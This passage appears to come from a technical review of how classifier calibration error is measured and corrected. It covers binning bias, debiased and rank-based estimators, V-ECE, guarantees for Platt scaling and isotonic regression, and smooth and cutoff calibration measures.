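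The distribution in this example is constructed to fit bins that were already chosen, and other bins can measure its error. Splitting these two bins where the labels switch, for example, would give the full error. For any fixed distribution, the binned error approaches the true error as the bins get narrower. Kumar and colleagues write that the true error of a continuous model may never be measurable with a finite number of bins, which is right in the sense that nobody knows beforehand how many bins are enough.

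Binning can still miss calibration error when the bins are chosen after seeing the data. For example, a model's predictions could be spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51, with the label alternating between 1 and 0 across 1,000 equal intervals in that range. Each of 15 uniform-mass bins then covers about 67 intervals, with almost as many zeros as ones, so the binned error is below 0.02 even though the true error is about 0.5.

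Estimators that don't use binning have this problem too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows this by adapting a result of Angelopoulos and colleagues. If a model's outputs include all values in some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any test set size, there is a distribution on which the average estimate misses the squared calibration error by at least 0.125.

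That number follows from the coin-toss argument behind the impossibility theorem for injective maps. For predictions very close to 0.5, the squared calibration error is near 0 if the labels are fresh coin tosses and near 0.25 if they are fixed in a huge population. The average estimate is nearly the same in both cases, so the best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each case.

### The VGG16 measurements

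Few people expect a real network to have labels that alternate in stripes, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether binning hides error in practice. They measured the top-label calibration of VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network was right on 64.3 percent of the images. Of the 50,000 validation images, they used 20,000 to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose uniform-mass bins, and the remaining 25,000 to measure the binned calibration error.

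With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. With more bins, the measured value rose to at least twice that, a statistically significant difference. On ImageNet, the measured value also rose when the metric was the ECE and when the bins were equal-width.

A repeat of the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used 1,000 images for fitting, 1,000 for choosing bins and 8,000 for measuring. The root-mean-square calibration error again tended to rise with the number of bins. The ECE results were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide. The CIFAR-10 network was right 93.1 percent of the time, which left much less miscalibration to detect, and the test set was smaller.

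Proposition 3.3 seems to explain the ImageNet result, since narrower bins leave less room for errors to cancel. But sampling noise also makes a binned estimate rise with the number of bins, regardless of any hidden error.

### How sampling noise inflates the estimate

Consider a model with $B$ possible outputs and a test set of $m$ examples. Let $m_s$ be the number of test examples with output $s$, $\hat p_s = m_s/m$ their share, and $\hat y_s$ their average label. The plug-in estimator puts these observed values straight into the definition of the squared calibration error:

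$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^2_{\mathrm{pl}} = \sum_{s} \hat p_s \,(s - \hat y_s)^2$$

The estimate $\hat y_s$ varies around the true frequency $y_s$ with variance $y_s(1-y_s)/m_s$, so on average $(s-\hat y_s)^2$ equals $(s-y_s)^2$ plus that variance. Multiplying by $\hat p_s$ turns the extra term into $y_s(1-y_s)/m$, which is at most $0.25/m$. Together, the $B$ outputs add at most $0.25B/m$ to the estimated squared error.

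This bias can be large. For a perfectly calibrated model with 15 distinct outputs near 0.5 and 1,000 test examples, the bias is 0.25 × 15/1,000 = 0.00375, whose square root is 0.061. The plug-in estimate of the calibration error is therefore about 6 percent, even though the true error is zero.

The same arithmetic applies to the VGG16 curves. Because the network was right on 64.3 percent of the images, the average of $y(1-y)$ over equally filled bins is at most 0.643 × 0.357 = 0.23. The table uses this value and the 25,000 measurement images. Its last column starts from an estimate of 0.02 at 15 bins, under the assumption that finer bins reveal no further error.

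| Bins | Largest bias in squared error | Estimate for a perfectly calibrated model | Estimate if finer bins uncover nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00014 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.00046 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.00092 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 150 | 0.00138 | 0.037 | 0.040 |

With about 150 bins, sampling noise alone could double an uncorrected estimate from 0.02 to 0.04. This assumes the worst case, in which $y(1-y)$ averages 0.23. The real average is probably well below that, because confident predictions are usually right. If it were 0.15, doubling the estimate would take about 215 bins. With 50 bins, noise could account for only part of the increase.

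Whether this matters depends on which estimator produced the curves, and the evidence on that is mixed. An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues thought the figure used the simple plug-in estimator, and asked what would happen with a corrected one. The reviewer wrote that the case against scaling methods would be weaker if the corrected estimates depended less on the number of bins. The published description of the experiment does not specify the estimator, only that the 90 percent confidence intervals came from 1,000 bootstrap resamples (test sets redrawn with replacement from the original).

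Ordinary bootstrap intervals would not remove the bias, and a statistically significant estimate can still be biased. The software that accompanies the paper, Kumar (2019), in *Uncertainty Calibration Library*, computes its intervals differently. Resampling the test set adds a second round of noise, so a bootstrap estimate exceeds the original estimate by about as much as the original exceeds the true calibration error. The library's routine doubles the plug-in estimate and subtracts a percentile of the bootstrap estimates, which cancels most of the bias. When a user asked on the project's code page why the routine starts from the uncorrected estimator (e-pet (2022), in *Bootstrap uncertainty details*), Kumar replied that the bootstrap does the debiasing.

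If the VGG16 curves came from that routine, noise explains little of the rise. If they show the plain plug-in estimate, noise could explain a good part of the rise, and perhaps all of it with 150 bins or more. Neither the paper nor Kumar's reply makes clear which estimate the curves show. The inequality is a theorem, so it holds regardless of the experiment, but the claim that VGG16's true calibration error was at least twice the 15-bin figure is less secure than it looks.

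### Correcting for the noise

Meteorologists published a correction in 2012. Since the bias of each term is the variance of an average label, one can estimate that variance from the same labels and subtract it:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^2_{\mathrm{db}} = \hat{\mathcal{E}}^2_{\mathrm{pl}} - \sum_{s} \hat p_s\, \frac{\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)}{m_s - 1}$$

Dividing by $m_s - 1$ instead of $m_s$ makes the fraction equal to the variance on average, so the estimator needs at least two test examples for each output.

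Suppose a model outputs only 0.3 and 0.7, each for 100 test examples, and that 35 of the examples given 0.3 are positive and 70 of those given 0.7 are. The gaps are 0.05 and 0, so the plug-in estimate of the squared error is 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00125, and its square root gives a calibration error of about 0.035. The correction is 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.3)/99 = 0.00221. Subtracting it from the plug-in estimate gives a debiased estimate of −0.00096.

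An estimate of a squared error can be negative even though the squared error itself cannot. If the true frequency is 0.3, the number of positives in a hundred has a standard deviation of 4.6, so 35 positives would not be unusual. The negative value means the gaps are smaller than chance alone would typically produce. An estimator that is right on average must sometimes be negative when the true error is zero, and replacing negative values with zero reintroduces some upward bias. With ten times the data and the same proportions, the plug-in estimate stays at 0.00125, the correction shrinks to 0.00022, and the debiased estimate is 0.00103. That would be good evidence of a real calibration error of about 0.03.

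The gain from debiasing is largest when a model has many outputs. Kumar and colleagues ask how many test examples are needed for the estimate to lie between half and one and a half times the true squared error $\mathcal{E}^2$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume that every output has probability at least $1/(2B)$, so that none is too rare to check. By their Theorem 5.3, the plug-in estimator achieves this if

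$$m \ge c\,\frac{B}{\mathcal{E}^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}$$

and by their Theorem 5.4, the debiased estimator achieves it if

$$m \ge c\,\frac{\sqrt{B}}{\mathcal{E}^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the data. The square root comes from cancellation between outputs, which in this case helps. The plug-in estimator's biases are all positive, so $B$ of them add up to something proportional to $B/m$. After the correction, the errors are positive for some outputs and negative for others, and a sum of $B$ independent errors with mean zero grows only like $\sqrt{B}$.

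The theorems leave $c$ unspecified, so they don't determine how large a test set should be. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 100 equally common outputs near 0.5 and the true calibration error is 0.02, whose square is 0.0004. The plug-in estimator's bias falls to 0.0002, half the squared calibration error, only at 125,000 test examples. By a normal approximation, the debiased estimator's standard deviation falls to 0.0002 at about 23,000. The debiased estimator's advantage shrinks as the test set grows with $B$ fixed, because sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, which affects both estimators, then dominates.

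Kumar and colleagues tested the two estimators on CIFAR-10. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate a VGG16 network and bin its outputs, separately for each class, into 10 or 100 bins. They treated the other 7,000 images as the whole population, so they could compute its calibration error exactly. They then drew test sets of various sizes from these 7,000 images with replacement, 1,000 test sets of each size, and compared both estimates with the exact value. The debiased estimates were much closer on average, especially with small test sets or 100 bins. With 10 bins, the typical errors of the two were similar, and the debiased estimator mainly helped by avoiding very bad estimates.

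The choice of estimator can change which model someone selects. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the goal was to find the model with the best Brier score among those whose upper confidence limit for calibration error was below 1.5 percent. The debiased estimator allowed 100 bins per class. The plug-in estimator allowed only 15 because its inflated values disqualified models with more bins, and the resulting Brier score was 13 percent worse.

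The ECE is harder to correct, since the bias of an absolute value depends on the size of the gap. With 100 labels and a true frequency of 0.5, the average label differs from that frequency by about 0.04 on average. All of that difference counts as bias if the true gap is zero, but if the true gap is 0.2, errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Kumar and colleagues suggest drawing new average labels from a normal distribution around the observed ones, measuring how much the estimate rises, and subtracting that amount. This worked well in their resampling tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but they call it a heuristic and prove no guarantee.

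### Why the guarantees stop at binned models

Both theorems require every output to recur many times in the test set. Platt scaling gives nearly every input its own output, so 25,000 test images yield close to 25,000 different predictions with one label each. One label provides very little information about a frequency, and the debiased formula would divide by zero.

One can still group the predictions into bins and use the debiased formula to get a good estimate of the binned calibration error, which by Proposition 3.3 is a lower bound on the true calibration error. A clearly positive estimate therefore shows that the model is miscalibrated, but an estimate near zero doesn't rule out miscalibration, because errors can cancel within a bin.

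The binned version's calibration error is a lower bound on the smooth curve's, so a small binned error does not show that the curve's error is also small. In Example 3.2, the binned version is perfectly calibrated while the curve is off by almost 0.5 everywhere. This rules out a suggestion from another reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper, which was to deploy the smooth curve and use its binned version only to check that the curve's error is small.

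A method whose final output is binned avoids this difficulty, because the model tested is the one users receive. If histogram binning outputs 0.75 for a thousand test cases, their average label estimates the frequency that 0.75 should match. The same holds for scaling-binning. Either method's outputs may still be miscalibrated, but a test set of reasonable size will show it.

### Estimators from 2022 to 2026

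Platt scaling and temperature scaling remain in use, so researchers have kept looking for better ways to measure the calibration error of continuous models. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022), Roelofs and colleagues proposed increasing the number of uniform-mass bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This method relies on the true frequency rising with the score. In the three-score example, the frequencies are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, so the method would reject the bins that reveal the full error.

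Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration error without bins. Suppose two cases have the same prediction $f$ and independent labels $Y$ and $Y'$. The average of $(Y-f)(Y'-f)$ is then exactly $(C-f)^2$, where $C$ is the true frequency of positive labels. There is no noise term because the labels are independent. For a prediction of 0.7, the product is 0.09 if both labels are positive, −0.21 if one is, and 0.49 if neither is. When the true frequency is 0.7, these outcomes have probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average is zero. When it is 0.5, the average is $(0.5-0.7)^2 = 0.04$.

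With continuous outputs, no two test cases share a prediction, so the method uses neighbours instead. Sort the test set so that $f_1 \le f_2 \le \dots \le f_m$ and compute

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(y_i - f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1})$$

Despite its name, this estimates the squared calibration error. For any distribution with continuous outputs, its average lies between zero and the true squared error. The average falls short of the true value by at most $(V+1)/m$, where $V$ measures how irregular the miscalibration is. Specifically, $V$ is the total variation of $C - f$, meaning the sum of all its rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1.

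For the 1,000 alternating stripes, $V$ is about 1,000, so with 25,000 test examples the shortfall is at most 0.04. The true squared error is 0.25, so the rank estimate would average at least 0.21, whereas an estimate from 15 bins would be close to zero. In the huge population used in the impossibility argument, the labels switch hundreds of millions of times, so the bound is useless. Chatterjee and Barber consider limited variation a mild assumption because standard classifiers usually learn smooth or monotone functions. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it for a particular network from a test set alone.

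Assuming a value for $V$ gives an upper limit on the calibration error, which no binned estimate provides, but the limit is loose. For any distribution, the rank estimate lies within $\sqrt{81\log(2/\delta)/(32m)}$ of its average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 25,000 examples and 90 percent confidence, that margin is 0.017, so even an estimate of zero would guarantee only that the calibration error is below about 0.13.

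The noise is typically much smaller than this guarantee allows, but still considerable. For a calibrated model with predictions near 0.5, the standard deviation of the rank estimate is about $0.25/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.0016 for 25,000 examples. A calibration error of 0.02 is 0.0004 when squared, which is too small to distinguish from that noise. The debiased estimator with 15 bins has a standard deviation of about 0.00006 in the same situation, because it averages over many more labels. The rank estimate therefore suits large or very irregular errors, while the debiased estimator with a few bins needs far less data to detect small, smooth miscalibration.

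Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use recalibration to measure calibration error. The squared calibration error is the largest drop in Brier score that any recalibration map can achieve. Their estimator fits a flexible map to four fifths of the test set and measures the drop on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. A fitted map cannot do better than the best possible map, so the average estimate cannot exceed the true value. This holds for every distribution, provided that no map is scored on examples used to fit it.

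Their main advance is to do the same for the ECE, which is not a drop in the Brier score or in any other fixed loss of that type. In the two-class case, with $\hat g$ as the fitted map, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{sign}\left(\hat g(f_i)-f_i\right)(y_i - f_i)$$

The ECE estimate depends only on the direction of each correction, not its size. In the three-score example, a map that moves 0.3 down, 0.5 up and 0.7 down gives (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.267, the true ECE. If the map wrongly moves 0.7 up, the estimate drops to (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133. The direction is easiest to get right where the model is badly off, and a mistake where the model is nearly right changes the estimate little. For the squared error, the size of the correction also matters, because the estimate falls short by the average squared distance between $\hat g$ and the true frequencies.

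To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed models with a known calibration error. They took 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data from the CalArena benchmark, used real outcomes to estimate how each one's true frequencies depended on its predictions, and drew new labels from the estimated frequencies. Among 17 estimators, V-ECE was the most accurate at estimating the squared calibration error, though it was statistically tied with one of its variants. It beat the debiased estimator, whose guarantee doesn't extend to classifiers with continuous outputs. For estimating the ECE, a V-ECE variant that uses beta calibration as the fitted map came first, and the default version tied with several others, including the plain binned ECE with 15 uniform-mass bins.

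V-ECE usually underestimates calibration error, as the theory implies. Its median estimate was 84 percent of the true ECE but only 37 percent of the true squared error. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same examples overestimated the ECE in 69 to 98 percent of trials. The theoretical limit on V-ECE and its variants holds on average but not on every test set, so they also overestimated the ECE in 13 to 34 percent of trials. Many of the classifiers were already close to calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and every estimator does worst in that range. The learned frequencies also only approximate the real ones, and tabular classifiers may be miscalibrated in different ways from image networks.

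The estimators that reuse the same examples are biased upward, but they ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by ECE better than V-ECE did. A bias that is about the same for all eight classifiers does not change their order.

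## When does Platt scaling come with a guarantee?

If the true frequency of the event is a sigmoid function of the score, the calibration error of Platt scaling is guaranteed to shrink towards zero as the recalibration set grows. Without that assumption, the fitted curve is guaranteed only to be nearly as well calibrated as the best sigmoid, which may itself be poorly calibrated.

One can also defend Platt scaling by measuring calibration differently. Calibration error can jump after a tiny change in the predictions, so researchers have proposed measures that are less sensitive to such changes. Platt scaling has no general guarantee under these measures either, but one can check on a test set whether a particular model does well on them.

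### Nearly as good as the best sigmoid

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a family of injective curves with a few parameters, such as the sigmoids with non-zero slope, and let $\hat g$ be the curve in it that fits the recalibration set best. Lemma D.3 of Kumar and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat g)^2 \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{CE}(g)^2 + \frac{c}{n}$$

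where $\mathrm{CE}(g)$ is the calibration error after recalibration with $g$. The constant $c$ depends on $\delta$, the family and the data distribution, but not on $n$.

The proof relies on injectivity, the same property that rules out a distribution-free guarantee. All injective maps have the same refinement error, so if one sigmoid's Brier score is 0.01 lower than another's, its squared calibration error is also exactly 0.01 lower. Minimizing calibration error, which depends on unknown frequencies, therefore reduces to minimizing the Brier score, which is ordinary curve fitting. Under standard regularity conditions, the fitted parameters are within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best ones. The Brier score is flat at its minimum, so a small parameter error raises it in proportion to the square of that error, which gives the $1/n$.

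The lemma covers curves fitted by squared error, whereas Platt scaling minimises log-loss. If the true curve is a sigmoid, it minimises both losses. Otherwise, different sigmoids can minimise the two losses, though the difference may be small. In the three-score example, the sigmoid fitted by log-loss has a calibration error of 0.283, compared with 0.282 for the best sigmoid with a non-zero slope.

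That example also shows that a relative guarantee can hold even when the calibration error is large. In the huge population from the impossibility proof, even the best sigmoid has a calibration error close to 0.5, so the lemma is consistent with Theorem 3. A user also can't calculate $c$ from the data, because the proof uses a limit theorem that doesn't specify how large $n$ must be.

If the true curve is a sigmoid, the first term is zero and the guarantee is strong. For a two-parameter sigmoid fitted by log-loss, standard large-sample theory then gives an average squared calibration error of at most about $0.5/n$. This corresponds to a calibration error of about 0.022 with 1,000 recalibration examples and 0.01 with 5,000.

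A sigmoid is exactly right if the scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both. Suppose the scores have mean 2 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive at score $z$ are $0.75z - 0.375$. These are linear in $z$, so the probability follows a Platt curve. If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain a $z^2$ term, and no sigmoid fits exactly.

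Enlarging the family may lower the first term of the bound and never raises it. Beta calibration maps a probability $p$ to $\sigma(a\log p - b\log(1-p) + c)$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ fitted to data. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that this includes Platt scaling as the case $a = b$. The best beta curve is therefore at least as well calibrated as the best sigmoid, but beta calibration has one more parameter to estimate.

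### A setting where Platt scaling finds the right curve

Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that Platt scaling converges to perfect calibration under a specific data model. The inputs are normally distributed vectors of $d$ features, and the probability of a positive label is a link function, such as a sigmoid, applied to a weighted sum of the features. A linear classifier estimates these weights from training examples. When there are about as many features as examples, the estimated weights can point in quite a different direction from the true weights, and the classifier's probabilities can be badly miscalibrated.

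The angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true weights determines the correction. Scale the estimated and true scores so that each has a variance of 1. Among cases with an estimated score of $u$, the true score is normally distributed with mean $u\cos\theta$ and variance $\sin^2\theta$. The true frequency at $u$ is the link function $\sigma$ averaged over that spread:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma(u\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta)\right], \qquad Z \sim N(0,1)$$

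Li and Sur's method, angular calibration, estimates the angle and computes this average. For example, at an angle of 60 degrees, an estimated score of 2 corresponds to true scores centred on 1. If the link is the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$, applying it directly to the estimated score gives a probability of 0.98, while averaging it over the true scores gives 0.78.

Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normal noise gives another cumulative normal curve with a gentler slope. So if the link has this shape and Platt scaling uses the same link, Platt scaling can fit the true curve. By Theorem 5.1, the fitted curve converges to the true curve as the recalibration set grows, while the classifier stays fixed. The limit is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest expected squared error and log-loss of any function of the classifier's score.

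The usual sigmoid meets the condition on the link only approximately, since $\sigma(x)$ is close to $\Phi(0.63x)$. Li and Sur ran a simulation with a sigmoid link, 1,000 training examples and 2,000 features. Their formula predicted a slope of 0.299 and an intercept of −0.160, and Platt scaling on 20,000 recalibration examples gave 0.340 and −0.152. With only 100 recalibration examples, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the classifier. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

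Li and Sur also used real features with simulated labels. On features from a ResNet-34 image network, Platt scaling lowered the binned ECE from 0.124 to 0.056 with 100 recalibration examples and to 0.026 with 500. On sentence embeddings from a language model, it lowered the binned ECE from 0.139 to 0.093 with 100 examples and to 0.068 with 500. Because the labels were simulated from the assumed model, these experiments test whether the theory holds for features that are not normally distributed, but not whether real labels follow the model.

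### Why the input should be a logit

Applying the sigmoid to a probability instead of a logit changes the assumed curve, and this can make it wrong even when the right correction is simple. Undersampling is a good example. When positives are rare, developers often train on all the positives but only a random fraction $\pi_0$ of the negatives, which makes the model overestimate the probability of a positive. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, consider a model whose probability $\gamma$ is exactly right for the reduced training data. The right probability $p$ for the full population then satisfies

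$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} + \log \pi_0$$

Platt scaling on logits can match this exactly, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of $\log\pi_0$. Platt scaling on probabilities could match it only if the left-hand side were linear in $\gamma$, which it is not. If developers keep 1 percent of the negatives, $\gamma$ values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to true probabilities of 0.010, 0.083 and 0.497. The log-odds rise by 2.2 as $\gamma$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and by 2.4 as it goes from 0.9 to 0.99, a step less than a quarter as long.

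Phelps and colleagues followed this proof with a simulation study and a forestry case study, and concluded that nobody should use the probability version after undersampling "without critical thought". The probability version is the right choice for models whose predictions are related to the right probabilities by a sigmoid on the probability scale. Such models' predictions are typically too close to 0.5. For other cases, Phelps and colleagues recommend using the logit as input and replacing the straight line with a flexible smooth curve.

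Recent work often uses the logit version. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) converts forecast probabilities into logits before fitting the sigmoid, and also tests a variant with a separate intercept adjustment for each of nine question sources. Several forecasts can concern the same question, so the evaluation may be optimistic when some of them are in the fitting data and others are in the evaluation data. Lemma D.3 would not apply directly to such data because it assumes independent examples.

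### A measure that jumps

Nearly constant outputs can cause a jump in calibration error even when a model has only two different outputs. Suppose a model outputs 0.499 for cases that are always positive and 0.501 for equally common cases that are always negative. Its calibration error and true ECE are both 0.501. If it instead outputs 0.5 for every case, both are zero.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a nearly identical example to argue that the ECE overstates how far a typical neural network is from being calibrated. A network is likely to give every input a different output, so tiny differences between outputs can inflate its ECE in the same way. Binning doesn't solve this problem, because the binned ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. With 15 equal-width bins, 0.499 and 0.501 share a bin and the binned ECE is 0. With 10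 bins, an edge at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.501.

Kumar and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by asking for a measure that still captures calibration but is measurable for scaling methods. Several candidates now exist, and most of them fit one formula:

$$\sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\right]$$

The function $w$ gives each output a weight between −1 and 1, and the measure is the largest value that any allowed $w$ gives. If every function is allowed, the largest value comes from setting $w$ to 1 where predictions are too low and −1 where they are too high, and it equals the true ECE. Allowing fewer functions can only lower the measure or leave it unchanged.

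The smooth calibration error allows only weights that change no faster than the output does. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can then differ by at most 0.002, so the two opposite gaps almost cancel and the error is 0.0005. Błasiok and colleagues show that this quantity is closely related to the distance from calibration, which the previous sections described in words:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|$$

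The smooth calibration error is at most twice this distance and at least a constant times its square. Predictions and labels alone cannot determine the distance much more precisely than these bounds do, because it also depends on the inputs.

Smooth ECE is a related measure that averages the differences $Y - f(X)$ over nearby predictions, weighted by a bell curve. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method looks for the curve width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so the user does not have to choose it. Logit smoothing, from *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), instead adds random noise to the logits and estimates the ECE of the noisy model.

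Cutoff Calibration Error, which Rossellini and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks at intervals of predictions:

$$\sup_{\text{intervals } I}\; \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\right]\right|$$

For each interval, it multiplies the average gap between label and prediction by the share of cases in the interval. The error is the largest such value over all intervals. Because the intervals are not fixed in advance, as bins are, a badly placed edge cannot make opposite errors cancel. For the model with outputs of 0.499 and 0.501, an interval that contains only one of them gives 0.501 × 0.5, or about 0.251.

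| Model | True ECE | Cutoff Calibration Error | Smooth ECE | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5, half the cases positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.251 | about 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Platt scaling, three-score example | 0.267 | 0.133 | about 0.12 | 0.044 to 0.133 |

The gentler measures differ greatly from the ECE for the second model, but much less for Platt scaling in the three-score example, where the shape of the curve leaves large errors at well-separated outputs.

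### What Platt scaling and isotonic regression achieve

Changing the measure of calibration error does not give Platt scaling a distribution-free guarantee. In Rossellini and colleagues' four-score example, as in the three-score one, the recalibrated model remains a positive distance from calibration even with unlimited data. Its Cutoff Calibration Error and ECE are also positive, because all three measures are zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

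Isotonic regression does have a guarantee for the Cutoff Calibration Error. Rossellini and colleagues prove that on every distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{30 + 2\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Isotonic regression outputs the average label on each flat step of its curve. On the recalibration set, the gaps between labels and outputs therefore sum to zero within each step, and so within any interval of outputs. The remaining error comes from the difference between the sample and the population. This difference is small for all intervals at once, because intervals are too simple to fit the noise in the labels closely.

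The constants in this bound are large. At 90 percent confidence, the bound is 0.49 with 5,000 recalibration examples and falls to 0.05 only with about 490,000. It therefore guarantees that the error goes to zero on every distribution as the recalibration set grows, but gives little information about the error for sets of ordinary size.

Platt scaling can get a similar guarantee if the user checks the fit. Rossellini and colleagues propose computing the Cutoff Calibration Error of the fitted sigmoid on the recalibration set and keeping the sigmoid only if the error is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, the method outputs the overall average label for every case. The resulting bound is the isotonic regression bound plus the tolerance.

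This check is weak at ordinary sample sizes. The suggested tolerance is about $22.4/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.32 for 5,000 examples. In the three-score example the sigmoid's error is 0.133, and the tolerance only falls below that at about 28,000 examples. The fallback also discards everything the network has learned, because it predicts a constant. Falling back on isotonic regression instead would keep the same bound, because its error on the recalibration set is also zero.

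A separate test set can measure the Cutoff Calibration Error of any fixed model, including one with continuous outputs. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimate is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is now the number of test examples. With 25,000 examples and 90 percent confidence, that margin is 0.14. The estimate is usually much closer than that. For a calibrated model with predictions near 0.5, it would average about 0.005, and the true value is 0.

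### What a decision-maker keeps under each measure

Suppose a person acts whenever the predicted probability is at least $\tau$. The loss is $\tau$ if they act and the event doesn't happen, and $1-\tau$ if they don't act and it does. The average loss is then smallest if they act exactly when the true frequency is at least $\tau$. Rossellini and colleagues compare the average loss from trusting the model's predictions with that of the best rule that uses the same predictions differently.

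The decision-maker's loss exceeds that of any other rule by at most the ECE. Cutoff Calibration Error gives a bound of twice its value, but only in comparison with monotone rules, which act on all predictions above some threshold or on all those below one. Rossellini and colleagues consider this comparison more realistic, since nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent.

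A small distance from calibration gives no guarantee of this kind, as the earlier example with outputs near 0.75 showed. But the harm depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model with outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 has an average decision loss of 0.5, while a constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6, both lead to the same actions and the same loss.

A small distance therefore still gives some protection. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smooth calibration error controls how much a decision-maker could gain by adjusting the predictions, provided that both the adjustment and the loss vary gradually with the prediction, which excludes hard thresholds. Further processing can't fully fix this. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), no method that starts from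 predictions at distance $\varepsilon$ can guarantee an expected ECE below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/8 + \varepsilon/2$. For a distance of 0.01, this bound is 0.0175.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, with enough recalibration examples, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best non-decreasing curve for every bounded proper loss. A loss is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its expected value. Sigmoids with a positive slope are non-decreasing, so isotonic regression nearly matches or beats the best of them whichever of these losses the decision-maker uses, without assuming that the true curve is a sigmoid. This weakens the case for Platt scaling when data are plentiful. Platt scaling's advantage is that it needs few examples when the true curve is roughly a sigmoid.

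### Can anyone check that the true curve is smooth?

A defender of Platt scaling could keep the ECE and assume instead that the true frequency changes gradually with the prediction. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives a bound for this case. If the frequency changes by at most $L$ times the change in the prediction, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \left(1 + 2\sqrt{2(1+L)}\right)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}$$

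where smCE is the smooth calibration error. The bound is loose. With $L = 1$, a smooth calibration error of 0.001 guarantees only that the ECE is at most about 0.22.

Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can verify smoothness in practice, and that we should be able to measure the calibration error without untestable assumptions about $L$. They are right that data cannot confirm smoothness. A large test set can show that a particular value of $L$ is too small, but it cannot show that any value is large enough, because the true frequency could always alternate too finely for the test set to reveal.

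Because of this objection, nobody can justify an upper limit on the ECE of a Platt-scaled network without stating an assumption. The objection matters less for decisions, because nobody can find a decision rule that exploits alternations too fine for any available sample to reveal. The ECE compares the model with a rule that only someone who already knew the true curve could use.

The objection also doesn't apply to the Cutoff Calibration Error, which can be estimated without assuming smoothness. A clearly positive estimate shows that the fitted sigmoid is wrong, and a small one limits the extra loss compared with monotone rules. Bounding the ECE itself without assumptions requires giving up continuous outputs, as histogram binning does.

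## How does histogram binning trade calibration against sampling error?

With more bins, histogram binning preserves more of the model's distinctions between cases, but each output is averaged from fewer labels and tends to be further from the true frequency. The best number of bins usually grows roughly as the cube root of the number of recalibration examples. In exchange for some lost distinctions and sampling error, histogram binning has a calibration guarantee that holds for every data distribution, which is impossible for Platt scaling or any other injective map.

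### The best number of bins

Suppose the true frequencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rise with the model's score. With $B$ uniform-mass bins, each bin holds $n/B$ labels and covers a range of true frequencies $1/B$ wide. With ten bins, for example, the lowest covers frequencies from 0 to 0.1.

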